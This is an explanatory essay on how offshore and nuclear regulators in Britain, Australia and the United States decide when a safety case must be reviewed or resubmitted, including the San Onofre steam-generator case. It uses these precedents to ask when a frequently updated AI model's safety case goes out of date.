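# Periodic safety review and material-change resubmission as precedents for frequently updated AI models

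## What an accepted safety case covers, and what can change in an AI system

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, companies that run offshore oil and gas installations or nuclear plants must have one and keep it valid for as long as they operate. They review the whole case at fixed intervals and get the regulator's agreement before making sufficiently important changes. Some AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their models, and keeping these valid is harder to do on a fixed schedule because a developer may alter a deployed model every few weeks. The industrial duties are an obvious source of rules for deciding when an AI safety case is out of date. How well they fit depends first on what an offshore regulator accepts.

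### The offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, set off fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed failures of communication and weak management control. The Energy Secretary told Parliament that Cullen's principal recommendation was that every operator should present a safety case, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case (Hansard, 1990).

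The first regulations on this model took effect on 31 May 1993, according to an evaluation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Barrell, the head of HSE's offshore division, answered critics of formal acceptance in a 1992 paper, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, by comparing the offshore rules with those for onshore chemical plants. An onshore company only had to give the regulator certain information, whereas an offshore operator would have to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. Barrell argued that it would be inconsistent for a regulator to demand this demonstration and then give no verdict on it. Barrell added that people on an isolated platform are unusually exposed when something goes wrong, and that acceptance gives them extra assurance.

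To see what the verdict covers, suppose a gas platform has thirty people aboard, two compressors and a shelter where people can wait for rescue. Its operator is the duty holder, the company legally responsible for the installation and its safety case. (For an installation that produces nothing, such as a mobile drilling rig, the duty holder is the owner.) The worst foreseeable accident is a fire caused by a gas leak at a compressor. The operator protects against it with gas detectors, shut-off valves, a fire wall and the shelter. These are safety-critical controls, meaning technical or organisational measures the safety case relies on to prevent or limit a major accident. The law in force, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, calls the physical controls "safety and environmental-critical elements", a narrower term, and expressly includes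 computer programs among them.

The operator might argue that the valves trap a known quantity of gas between them, which can burn for twenty minutes at most, while the fire wall holds for an hour and the shelter has room for thirty people. The operator must also show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and assessed how likely and how severe each would be, that its management system is adequate, including how it deals with contractors, and that it has arranged for audits by people independent enough to be objective.

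Acceptance is the regulator's formal decision that a safety case, or a revision of it, meets the legal requirements. For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State, and the operator may not start work until they have accepted the case. They accept an argument about a specific platform, with two compressors, valves of a certain speed, thirty people and a particular management. The configuration, uses, assumptions and controls in that argument form the baseline. The term is not in the Regulations, but the idea appears throughout them. After acceptance, the operator must follow the procedures in the case that affect safety. The baseline is also tied to a date, because a case need only contain what the duty holder could reasonably address when submitting it.

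In British law, "safe enough" means that duty holders have reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A duty holder must adopt a safety measure even if it costs more than its benefits are worth, unless the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The duty holder must show that disproportion. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* illustrates the test with two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. On the example platform, the operator would have to fit faster valves or show that their cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

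HSE usually settles such questions by comparing the duty holder's measures with recognised good practice. If a new technology has no relevant good practice, the comparison of risk and sacrifice has to start from first principles, and AI is roughly in this position. ALARP does not require zero risk or oblige an operator to bring an old plant up to every modern standard. If sound evidence shows that a hazard is worse than people thought, HSE presses for stronger controls, and if the hazard turns out to be milder, it accepts weaker ones.

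HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, from 2006, states that offshore regulations no longer explicitly require a case to demonstrate ALARP. The case must show compliance with health and safety law as a whole, which includes the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE reported in 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, so the guidance may change, but the review cannot overturn the court's test.

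### Reviewing, revising, resubmitting, accepting

Four acts keep a case current, and it is easy to run them together.

Reviewing a safety case means re-examining it. After some years, the operator of the example platform might check that the valves still close on time, that no more than thirty people sleep aboard, and that the fire calculations are still valid. If everything is in order, the operator sends the regulator a summary and leaves the case unchanged.

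Revising a safety case means changing its text or evidence. A small revision, such as correcting the model number of a radio, takes effect without anyone outside the company agreeing to it. Revisions of some kind are a normal part of an installation's life. *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the offshore trade body OEUK, quotes the official description of safety cases as "living" documents.

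An operator must resubmit its safety case for a material change, which means sending a revised version to the regulator for acceptance. HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011) describes a material change as one likely to change the basis on which the regulator accepted the case. For example, if the operator added a third compressor, more gas would lie between the valves, a fire could burn for longer, and the claim about the fire wall would need new support. A material change need not be physical. HSE's examples include new ownership or operatorship, because a new company may bring a new management system. The existing acceptance still passes to the new company, since the law treats everything the old duty holder did as done by the new one.

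Only the regulator can perform the fourth act, acceptance. Neither submitting the documents nor reaching the end of a waiting period counts as acceptance. A material revision has no legal effect until the regulator accepts it, and the operator must follow the earlier version until then. In law, the "current safety case" is the case the regulator first accepted, together with any revisions that it has since accepted or that needed no acceptance. On the online portal for duty holders, the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR), through which HSE and the Secretary of State work together, gives separate instructions for a new case, a material change, a thorough review and a revision. Drafters should make similar distinctions, because a duty to "update" a safety case could mean a review, a revision or a resubmission, and only resubmission puts the new argument before someone who can refuse it.

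The duty holder assesses and authorises most changes on a platform through an internal procedure called management of change, without submitting them to the regulator. This allows cumulative change, the combined effect of several changes that were each too small to require resubmission. For example, ten small additions to the pipework could put as much extra gas between the valves as a third compressor would.

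### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is a date, change, finding or order that obliges the duty holder to review or revise the safety case.

A fixed date is the crudest trigger for a review, but it works even if nobody notices a problem. Corrosion, staff turnover and cumulative change can all weaken a safety argument without any single event that would prompt someone to re-examine it. Offshore safety cases must be thoroughly reviewed at least every five years.

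A change is different because the duty holder plans it. If the operator wants a third compressor, it can assess the effect and wait for an answer before buying one.

Such a wait is not possible with new knowledge. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that valves of this type stick in cold weather. The safety case was already wrong before the discovery, although nobody has changed the platform. HSE expects duty holders to update their cases for changing knowledge as well as for changing conditions. A drafter has to allow for the fact that the system is already operating under a faulty safety case, and that someone must decide what happens while the duty holder corrects it.

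The last kind of trigger is a regulator's order. Offshore, the regulator can direct the duty holder to review or revise its safety case. If the regulator does not accept the revision, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating. An order is useful when the regulator knows something the duty holder does not, or when the two disagree about whether anything important has happened.

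### The parts of an AI system that can change

A deployed AI system also has a configuration, uses, assumptions and controls, but far more of it changes. In this illustration, which no regulator or developer has adopted, a developer argues that its chatbot cannot give an unskilled person serious help with a cyberattack. As evidence, it reports that the model failed a set of attack tasks and that a filter blocks most requests for this kind of help. Each of the following parts can change while the others stay the same, and each change could invalidate the argument.

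The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights from one point in training. A fine-tune is a model produced by further training an existing one, often on a small or specialised dataset. Test results describe the checkpoint that was tested. If the developer tested one checkpoint and released a later one under the same product name, its evidence is about a model closely related to the product rather than the product itself.

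The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The developer or a business customer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model.

The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A model that failed the attack tasks when it could only write one answer may pass them when a scaffold lets it run code, read the error message and try again.

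Inference compute is the computation a system uses to produce an answer, as distinct from the computation used to train it. More of it can mean longer reasoning, or many attempts from which software picks the best. Users can often choose the level, and if a system fails a test at a low setting, that is weak evidence that it would fail at a high one.

Safeguards are measures against harmful use or behaviour. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests; classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers; monitoring; and limits on access. Refusal training works by changing the model's weights, so a new fine-tune can weaken it even if nobody intended to change a safeguard. The developer can also loosen a classifier without changing the weights, for example after complaints that it blocks harmless questions.

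Finally, who has access can change. A developer may open a system first to a few vetted testers, then to paying customers and then to everyone, and may let some customers fine-tune it. A developer that publishes the weights cannot take the copies back, and anyone with suitable hardware can then alter every other part of the system.

New knowledge can also make the chatbot's safety case fail, as the platform's did when the valves turned out to stick. This would happen if someone published a way of wording requests that gets past the filter. Responsibility is harder to assign for an AI system than for an offshore installation, which has one duty holder. One company may train the weights, a second may write the system prompt and the scaffold, and a user may set the compute.

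Since acceptance attaches to a baseline, which departures from that baseline should end the acceptance, which should qualify it (for example, by letting use continue under conditions), and which should leave it alone? If every departure ended acceptance, a developer that edits its system prompt each week would hardly ever have a valid case. But if only a new model name ended it, the developer could replace the scaffold, raise the compute and remove the filter under the same acceptance. HSE's idea of material change suggests a standard between these extremes, because it depends on how a change affects the safety argument, not on how much engineering the change involves. By that standard, a one-line edit that switches off the chatbot's filter is material, while a new checkpoint may not be, though someone would have to test it to find out.

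For most AI models, however, no regulator has accepted a safety case, so there is no acceptance for a change to end. Developers typically publish safety evidence about their own models and decide whether it is good enough for release. Some laws now require them to keep these documents up to date, but that is different from having a regulator judge the argument. The industrial duties can therefore transfer only in part.

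How much is lost in the transfer is debatable. Barrell held that a safety case also helps operators understand and control their own risks, and is not mainly a tool for the regulator. If that is right, a developer that sets a fixed baseline, reviews it on set dates and revises its safety argument when the system changes gets a good part of the benefit without a regulator. Piper Alpha is a reason for caution about how large that part is. Cullen found that senior managers at Occidental, the platform's operator, were "too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained", according to the Energy Secretary's summary in Hansard. A developer can review and revise its safety case alone, but resubmission requires someone outside the company who can reject it.

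## Deciding whether an offshore change must be resubmitted

An offshore company that wants to make a change is the first to decide whether to submit a revision, and the regulator can reject only the revisions it receives. British law sets a general standard for this decision, whether the change is material, while Australian law lists the circumstances that require a revision. Since June 2025 that list has included the loss of any control identified in the safety case as critical to safety, because the Australian government had concluded that operators often dealt with such losses internally.

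### Regulation 24, step by step

Regulation 24 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires a duty holder to revise its safety case "when appropriate", which includes whenever the installation undergoes a material change. If the duty holder decides that a change is material, it must send the regulator a version of the current case with the proposed revisions included and clearly marked, at least three months before they take effect. Revisions that relate to a combined operation need only six weeks' notice. In a combined operation, two installations work together and activity on one could affect the risk on the other, as when a drilling rig stands alongside a platform. The regulator can shorten either notice period.

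If the operator of the example platform wants its third compressor running on 1 October, it must send the marked-up case by 1 July, because the minimum notice is three months. Regulation 24 sets no deadline for the regulator's decision, and if the regulator finds the new fire calculations insufficiently detailed, it can require the operator to supply more information. 1 October is therefore the earliest date the operator can plan for, and the actual start may be later.

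Regulation 24 withholds legal effect only from the revised document and does not mention the compressor. Regulation 28 stops the operator from running the compressor, because it binds the operator to the current case. Together they produce the rule, as OEUK puts it, that nobody may make a material change until the regulator has accepted an updated case. A law that copied only regulation 24 would lack the provision that stops the operator from making the change before then.

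The Regulations specify whether three kinds of change are material. Moving a production installation to a new location or converting one to non-production use is always material, while a well operation never is. Well operators follow a separate procedure in which they notify the regulator 21 days before drilling and cannot start if it objects.

None of this has changed since ministers made the Regulations in 2015, but the *Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage and Offshore Hydrogen Production (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations* (2026) extended the regime to two new industries, for which HSE is the sole regulator. According to HSE, companies in both must now have safety cases. Regulation 24 applies to them with the same wording.

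### What HSE counts as material

HSE issued its information sheet on material change in 2011, under an earlier version of the Regulations, because some duty holders were still struggling to decide whether a change was material. The sheet expands the basic test, whether a change is likely to alter the basis of acceptance, into one that engineers can apply. A change is material if it merits a fresh look at how the operator controls risk, even if every measure then stays the same. In practice, HSE asks whether the change could directly or indirectly affect the risk of a major accident or the controls on it.

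Its examples of direct effects are:

- modifications or repairs to the structure, plant or equipment
- a larger quantity of oil or gas on board
- new technology or processes, or more complex operations
- new activities, or new types of combined operation
- new operational controls on risk

The last of these applies even when the operator thinks of the new control as an improvement, because the accepted argument did not cover that control. A new control can displace an old one or depend on people who already have other duties in an emergency.

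The indirect examples are a new owner or operator, a major change of contractor, and use of the installation beyond its original design life. None of these involves engineering work, at least at first. A contractor's staff may do the maintenance that the shut-off valves depend on, so replacing the contractor can weaken a claim about the valves even if the valves have not changed. An installation may pass its design life without any work being done on it that year, but the calculations behind the safety case were based on the installation being retired by then.

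HSE's guidance on the 2015 Regulations keeps the test. As quoted by OEUK, it covers both physical modifications and changes in operational management, provided they are "of sufficient significance". Readers must still judge which changes are significant enough, so OEUK's own guide works through examples for production installations. It gives each example a default answer on a five-point scale from "Yes" to "No" and lists the factors that would change that answer.

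HSE can challenge the duty holder's judgement, call in the safety case for inspection at any time, or direct a revision. It encourages duty holders who are in doubt to talk to their inspector early. When HSE receives a revision, it decides on the proposed change, though it may consider how the change affects the rest of the case. The weakness is that HSE needs some reason to look. An operator that wrongly judges a change immaterial submits nothing, and HSE may learn of the change only at an inspection or after an accident.

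### Australia's list

Regulation 2.30 of Australia's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* lists the circumstances in which an operator must submit a revised safety case "as soon as practicable". The examples below come from *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025), guidance for operators from Australia's regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). The last column shows what the operator still has to judge.

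| Circumstance | NOPSEMA's example | What the operator must judge |
|---|---|---|
| The technical knowledge behind the case is outdated | Vessels and pipes leak more often than the case assumed | Whether the case is still adequate |
| The operator proposes a modification or decommissioning outside the case | New process plant to raise production | Whether the case already deals with it adequately |
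| A series of proposed modifications would change the overall risk of major accidents | A register of small changes shows that the facility no longer matches its description | Whether the combined change in risk is significant |
| The operator proposes to change the safety management system | A reorganisation that may affect safety-critical controls | Whether the change is significant |
| A pipeline carries a different mixture | Petroleum of a composition the case does not cover | Very little |
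| Activities differ from those in the case | Starting production under a case that covers only construction and installation | Very little |
| A safety-critical control is lost or removed | Permanently disabling an unreliable subsea valve | Whether the control is really lost |
| Risk to people at or near the facility rises, at once or in steps | An invasion of disease-carrying pests | Whether the rise is significant |

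The first circumstance can arise without any change to the facility. If fires elsewhere show that a type of steelwork fails sooner than engineers had believed, every operator whose safety case relies on the old estimate has to consider a revision. The last circumstance covers any significant risk to health or safety, so it is wider than HSE's test, which concerns major accidents.

Two entries deal with cumulative change. The first covers a series of modifications the operator is proposing, and the second covers increases in risk that have already happened. NOPSEMA's register example fits the second at least as well as the first, since the operator discovers the combined effect of its small changes after making them. Under either entry, someone has to keep the register. Regulation 24 in Britain has no provision for cumulative change, though HSE acknowledges in its sheet that a change may "contribute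 to" a material one.

Applying the list takes judgment, because three of its eight entries depend on whether something is "significant". NOPSEMA defines a significant change as one likely to alter the basis on which it accepted the safety case, which is almost the same wording as HSE's test. NOPSEMA also reads "modification" narrowly, so work that cannot influence a major accident hazard or the facility's integrity will probably not need a revision. For example, an operator can turn a little-used storeroom into a gym without asking NOPSEMA, provided it assesses the risk internally.

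### Waiting for an answer

In Australia the time limit applies to the regulator. NOPSEMA has 30 days from receiving a revised safety case to accept it, reject it, or tell the operator that it needs longer and propose a timetable. It has 90 days for a new one. It may ask for further information, allowing at least ten days for the reply, and its policy is to ask only once about a revision. Before rejecting a revision, it must give the operator a reasonable chance to change and resubmit it. Resubmission restarts the 30 days.

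Before submitting a revised safety case for a modification, the operator must agree with NOPSEMA on how much of the design an independent validator will check, even if the answer is none. NOPSEMA will refuse a submission without that agreement, so an operator should allow more than the 30 days. According to the minister's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), a late decision is still valid and the old safety case stays in force until NOPSEMA accepts the new one, so an operator can't treat silence as consent.

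Keeping the old case in force works well when a change is still planned, such as the purchase of a compressor, but badly when the trigger has already happened. If a critical valve fails, the accepted case still describes a platform with a working valve, and a replacement case is probably weeks from acceptance.

Regulation 2.28 lets NOPSEMA consent in writing to an activity that departs from the safety case, but only if it is satisfied that the activity will not create a significant new risk or significantly increase an existing one. Its policy is to consent only in extraordinary circumstances, such as an urgent change to prevent or respond to a major accident, and never when the operator could have planned ahead. The operator must still review and assess the change fully, and NOPSEMA wants this done even for a brief departure that the operator has already reversed.

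Under British law, a duty holder that departs from its safety case has a defence in criminal proceedings if following the case would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety and there was too little time to revise it. If the duty holder's activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, it must reduce the risk, suspending the activity if necessary, and notify the regulator within 24 hours of taking those measures. A British operator may therefore act first and justify itself afterwards. This suits an emergency in which minutes matter better than the Australian approach, under which the operator asks first and the regulator can refuse.

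### Losses that operators handled internally

Most changes go through the operator's own management-of-change process, as both regulators want. NOPSEMA's examples include replacing a fire-water pump with an identical one and renewing worn netting on a helideck. Even a simple replacement can go wrong, though. In a case NOPSEMA describes, workers replaced the motor that drove a crane's main hoist with one that looked very similar and fitted the same position, but was the wrong size and had different torque. A week later, the motor failed while the crane was lowering a 50-tonne piece of equipment, and a part that broke loose killed a crew member.

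In that failure, somebody treated a replacement as like-for-like. In its *Offshore Oil and Gas Safety Review* (2020), by contrast, the Australian Government Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources said it understood that there had been "many instances" in which operators used management of change to deal with the loss of a safety-critical control. The rules already required a revised safety case for a significant increase in risk, but according to the department, operators had not understood that losing such a control counted as one.

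The department reported this without giving a count or naming operators, so the finding doesn't show how common the practice was. The mistake is easy to make, though. An operator whose gas detector has failed may send someone round with a portable one every hour and conclude that the risk is much the same as before. The department accepted management of change for a short, temporary loss covered by equivalent or better controls. It objected to operators using the procedure for permanent changes or to manage a significant rise in risk, when they should have submitted a revised case to the regulator.

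Under the rule that took effect on 12 June 2025, the safety case must identify which of its control measures are critical to safety. If the operator loses or removes one of them, or is going to, it must submit a revision. The operator now decides which losses are significant when it writes the list, rather than in the middle of a breakdown with production at stake. NOPSEMA sees the list when it accepts the safety case.

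The list of critical controls can be long. NOPSEMA's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*, a question-and-answer page with the same title as the law, says these controls can include management processes, maintenance procedures, the emergency plan and key personnel, as long as they guard against major accidents and appear in the formal safety assessment. Operators have a reason to keep the list short, since every control on it is a future trigger for resubmission. The rule's success will depend partly on how hard NOPSEMA questions omissions from the list.

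No revision is due if the control is out of service for testing, if the operator has stopped the related activity, or if NOPSEMA has agreed in writing that the trigger does not apply. Repair is not an exception, so if a critical valve spends three weeks in a workshop while production continues, the regulation appears to require a revision or a written agreement. Yet the *Explanatory Statement* describes the exceptions as covering a loss that is "only temporary", and NOPSEMA says the aim is to catch permanent loss. Before the rule took effect, NOPSEMA said it would develop guidance on the meaning of "loss or removal" and review the question case by case for the first 12 months. A drafter would do better to put a time limit in the rule itself.

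Failing to submit a revision that regulation 2.30 requires is a strict liability offence, so the prosecution need not prove intent or carelessness. The maximum fine for a company is 500 penalty units (federal law sets the value of a unit), and a court can instead impose a civil penalty of up to 5,000 units. The government said it chose strict liability because intent is extremely hard to prove in remote and complex operations, and high penalties because companies used to very large expenditure might treat a smaller fine as a cost of doing business.

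### A disabled valve and a rise in production

Two changes show where the tests agree and differ. The British answers here apply HSE's published test and are not rulings by HSE.

Suppose the example platform has a subsea isolation valve, which can close its export pipeline near the seabed. If a leak catches fire on the platform, the valve stops gas in the rest of the pipeline from flowing back and feeding the fire. The valve keeps sticking, and the operator wants to permanently disable it in the open position.

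In Australia, NOPSEMA uses this as an example of the 2025 trigger. If the valve is on the list of critical controls, the operator must submit a revision, even if it believes better gas detection makes up for the loss. It can make that argument in the revised case, where NOPSEMA will judge it. In Britain the operator has to work out the answer itself, but the reasoning is simple. The change is material because the valve exists to limit a major accident, disabling it modifies the plant, and without it a fire could outlast the hour for which the fire wall holds.

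Both answers depend on how the operator wrote the original case. If the argument had not relied on the valve, the Australian list might not include it, and a British operator could say that the basis of acceptance had not changed. Either regulator would then have good reason to ask why the platform had the valve.

A rise in production is less straightforward. If the operator adds process plant that the safety case does not address, Australian law requires a revision. In Britain the new plant is also a modification, and it probably increases the quantity of gas on board, which is another of HSE's direct examples.

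Now suppose the operator installs nothing and runs the existing plant 20% harder. It is doubtful that this modifies the facility, so an Australian operator would again have to make an open-ended judgement about whether the activities still match the case or whether risk has risen significantly. HSE's question is simpler, because it asks whether the higher flow could affect the risk of a major accident or its controls. It could if the fire calculations assumed a pressure or flow rate that the plant will now exceed.

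If the operator reaches the same level in five annual steps of just under 4%, each step may look trivial. Australian law expressly requires the operator to consider their combined effect. A British operator would have to infer that requirement from the general standard, or notice the cumulative change at the five-yearly review.

The operator might also have planned for this from the start. If the accepted case had analysed the platform at 120% of its initial output, neither test would ordinarily require a resubmission, because the regulator would already have accepted the higher rate. NOPSEMA encourages cases detailed enough to cover most eventualities. The drawback is that the regulator has to use today's evidence to assess conditions that may be years away.

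### An open standard or a list of triggers

The argument for an open standard is that nobody can list every change that matters. HSE's test covers a new contractor or an unfamiliar technology without an amendment to the law, and it excludes large engineering jobs that don't affect the safety argument. It also makes the operator think about why its platform is safe, whereas an operator with a list can stop once it finds that no entry applies.

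However, British operators have needed considerable help to apply the standard. HSE issued a sheet of examples in 2011, and OEUK, whose members include operators, still calls the decision "challenging" for duty holders. Operators are also probably more likely to miss a required resubmission than to make an unnecessary one. Resubmitting requires at least three months' notice, so an uncertain operator has a motive to judge the change immaterial.

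A list is easier to obey and to enforce. An inspector can establish that a valve on the critical list has been permanently shut down without having to prove that the change is significant, and strict liability is fairer when the duty is that definite. The 2020 finding is the best evidence for a list, because it concerns a foreseeable kind of change that a general test of significant risk had repeatedly failed to catch. But a list can miss changes that its drafters did not foresee, and it can catch trivial events along with serious ones, as the valve in the workshop shows.

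Both countries combine fixed rules with judgement. Britain has fixed rules for relocations, conversions and wells, while three of the entries on Australia's list depend on what is "significant". The Australian experience suggests naming the specific losses that should always go to the regulator and keeping a general test for everything else. That combination would also suit AI models, whose future changes are harder to list than a platform's. The operator would still need to record what its safety argument depends on before anything changes, because both tests compare the change with that record.

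## Grading modifications at nuclear plants

British nuclear sites sort modifications into several grades according to the harm that could follow if the change were badly designed or carried out, whereas offshore law only distinguishes material changes from all others. In the United States, eight criteria determine which changes need the regulator's approval. In 2010 and 2011, a Californian plant used this rule to install new steam generators without prior approval of their design. One leaked within a year, and the plant shut down and never restarted.

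### Licence Condition 22

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Britain and attaches numbered conditions to every licence. Condition 22 requires the licensee to run a system for controlling any modification or experiment on existing plant that may affect safety. The system must classify these changes by their safety significance, and the licensee must document why each one is safe.

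ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors reissued in April 2026, defines a modification as any alteration to buildings, plant, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. This includes changes to safety-related software and planned overrides of interlocks. Temporary changes also count, although a licensee may have a faster procedure for urgent ones.

Licensees write their own grading schemes. The guide describes four categories that inspectors may expect to find:

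| Category | What could follow if the change were badly conceived or carried out | Usual involvement of ONR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | A substantial increase in radiological risk, with a significant hazard off the site (for example, a dose above 5 millisieverts) | Usually approves it beforehand |
| 2 or B | A significant but less serious increase, mainly a hazard on the site or in the building | Receives information under an agreed procedure |
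| 3 or C | No significant increase in risk, and at most a minor hazard in the building | Normally none |
| 4 or D | No effect on nuclear safety, with any radiological hazard confined to the local work area | None |

(A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, and the American limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year.) A change also belongs in the top category if it would significantly alter the principles and arguments of the safety case. This criterion is close to the offshore idea of a material change.

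Suppose a site wants to replace the software that starts a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. The engineers expect the new version to be more reliable, which would reduce risk, but the licensee has to grade the change by what could happen if they are wrong. Faulty software could leave the pumps idle in an emergency, the fuel could overheat, and radioactive material could escape from the site. The change therefore goes in the top category, even if it is only a few lines of code.

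ONR tells inspectors to check that the licensee has graded a modification on its "unmitigated consequence", meaning the harm that would result if no safety system or other intervention limited it. Otherwise, almost any change at a well-protected plant could look harmless, because the licensee could point to something else that would catch the error. ONR allows some credit for mitigation at existing facilities, but only for proven safety systems that the modification clearly does not affect. In the example, the licensee might get some credit for a strong containment building, but none for the pumps.

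A modification's grade determines who must review it. For higher grades, ONR expects an independent assessment and a referral to the licensee's nuclear safety committee. ONR can also require its consent before a modification begins or moves from one stage to the next. According to ONR's guidance on permissions, only a formal consent releases such a hold point. ONR can order the licensee to halt a modification, and the licensee then needs consent to restart it.

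A licensee could try to avoid the top category by splitting one large modification into several small ones. ONR tells inspectors to look for this and to assess the combined effect of related changes, if necessary under a "master" proposal that covers them all. It also expects a register of every current and planned modification. These expectations are in guidance, not in the condition, but they address cumulative change more directly than Britain's offshore regulations do.

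### The eight American criteria

The American rule is 10 CFR 50.59 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). It dates from 1962, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its present criteria in 1999. Operators had complained that the older version was too strict, and some had dropped beneficial changes rather than seek approval.

Plants compare a proposed change with their final safety analysis report, which is roughly the American counterpart of a safety case. The current wording is in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (the eCFR is the federal government's online code of regulations). A plant may go ahead without approval only if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications alone and meets none of the eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment first if the change would:

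1. cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident already analysed in the report is likely to happen
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already analysed
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
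6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any already analysed
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that keep radioactive material in
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes and relies on.

The eighth criterion concerns calculation methods, because a plant that swapped a strict method for a lenient one could make a riskier design appear as safe as the old one. The plant may adjust part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It may replace the method only if the NRC has approved the new one "for the intended application".

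Most changes never face these criteria, because the plant first screens out those that don't adversely affect a design function or how the plant performs or evaluates it. Plants follow NEI 96-07, a handbook from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy body. The regulator, the NRC, endorsed the handbook in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). The NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reported in *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014) that a typical reactor goes through about 475 screenings a year and only about five full evaluations.

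The rule does not define "more than a minimal increase", but the NRC's staff gave a numerical test for consequences when explaining the 1999 version. An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the plant's already calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and if the resulting dose stays within the guideline value in the NRC reviewers' manual. Staff and industry agreed on the 10% figure, but in 1999 an advisory committee to the NRC complained that it lacked sufficient justification and asked for a fuller discussion of it and of incremental changes.

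A series of minimal increases can use up much of a plant's safety margin. Suppose the calculated dose for some accident is 5 units and the limit is 25. The gap is 20, so a change may add 10% of that, or 2 units. The next change starts from 7, because the rule treats earlier changes as part of the report, and it may add 10% of the remaining 18. After ten such changes, the dose is about 18 and the plant has used about two-thirds of its original margin. The 10% test alone would allow all ten changes, though the guideline value may stop the process earlier.

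The plant must keep a written evaluation explaining why a change did not need an amendment. At least every 24 months it must also send the NRC a brief description of its changes with a summary of each evaluation. The NRC may therefore first hear of a change long after the plant has made it.

### New steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison ran two reactors, Units 2 and 3, at the San Onofre plant near San Clemente. Each had two steam generators, large heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The tube walls also help keep radioactivity from escaping. Edison expected the deteriorating original generators to wear out before the reactors' licences expired in 2022. In 2004 it hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four replacements, in a project it expected to cost about $680 million.

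The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, and Edison planned no increase in power. However, each was 23.6 tons heavier and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, with a larger total surface area. Mitsubishi had also redesigned the bars meant to keep the tubes from vibrating.

Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it would make the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59. It did apply for amendments to the technical specifications, covering how to inspect and repair the tubes and how much pressure the containment building might face after an accident. The NRC approved these in June 2009. No amendment covered the design of the generators as a whole.

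Edison's screening identified three matters that needed a full evaluation, all concerning methods of calculation. In one, the analysts had calculated stresses with a computer program called ABAQUS, whereas the safety report described ANSYS. In the evaluation, Edison marked the first seven criteria as not applicable and answered "no" to the eighth. It concluded that it did not need an amendment.

Three NRC inspectors reviewed this evaluation and 34 other items in the late summer of 2009. The inspector assigned to the evaluation recalled spending two or three days on it, and said this was about his second inspection of this kind. The team reported no significant findings. Edison then installed the generators in Unit 2 and, about a year later, in Unit 3.

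On 31 January 2012 a steam generator tube in Unit 3 leaked, and the operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at one two-millionth of the annual limit, according to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, by three senior NRC officials (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). The damage to the generators was much more serious than the leak. More than 100 tubes had worn from rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests, which meant they might have burst in some accidents. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling, and inspectors eventually found the same kind of wear in two of its tubes.

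Edison proposed restarting Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days before inspecting the tubes again. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that this plan amounted to a licence amendment and that the public was entitled to a hearing. An NRC licensing board agreed in May 2013. On 7 June, before the NRC had decided on the restart, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently. Edison gave no reason in its letter to the NRC. The Commission later set aside the board's ruling because the closure had made the question moot.

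### The design error

The tubes wore out because of fluid-elastic instability, a vibration in which the water and steam flowing past the tubes' curved tops made them swing into each other. Mitsubishi's computer models had miscalculated the flow, so the tubes had much less margin against this vibration than the designers believed, and the redesigned bars did not press hard enough to hold the tubes still.

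A separate American rule requires plants to have designs checked by people other than the original designers. The NRC found that Edison had broken this rule by failing to verify the flow and vibration design. It rated the violation's significance as low to moderate for Unit 3 and very low for Unit 2, where no tube had leaked.

The NRC officials who reviewed the case considered the screening almost irrelevant to the leak. Dapas and colleagues pointed out that 10 CFR 50.59 does not verify a design. A plant is supposed to establish that the change works before it applies the eight criteria, so an unnoticed error cannot affect the answers. They concluded that the rule was still adequate, even for major components, and recommended better training and guidance.

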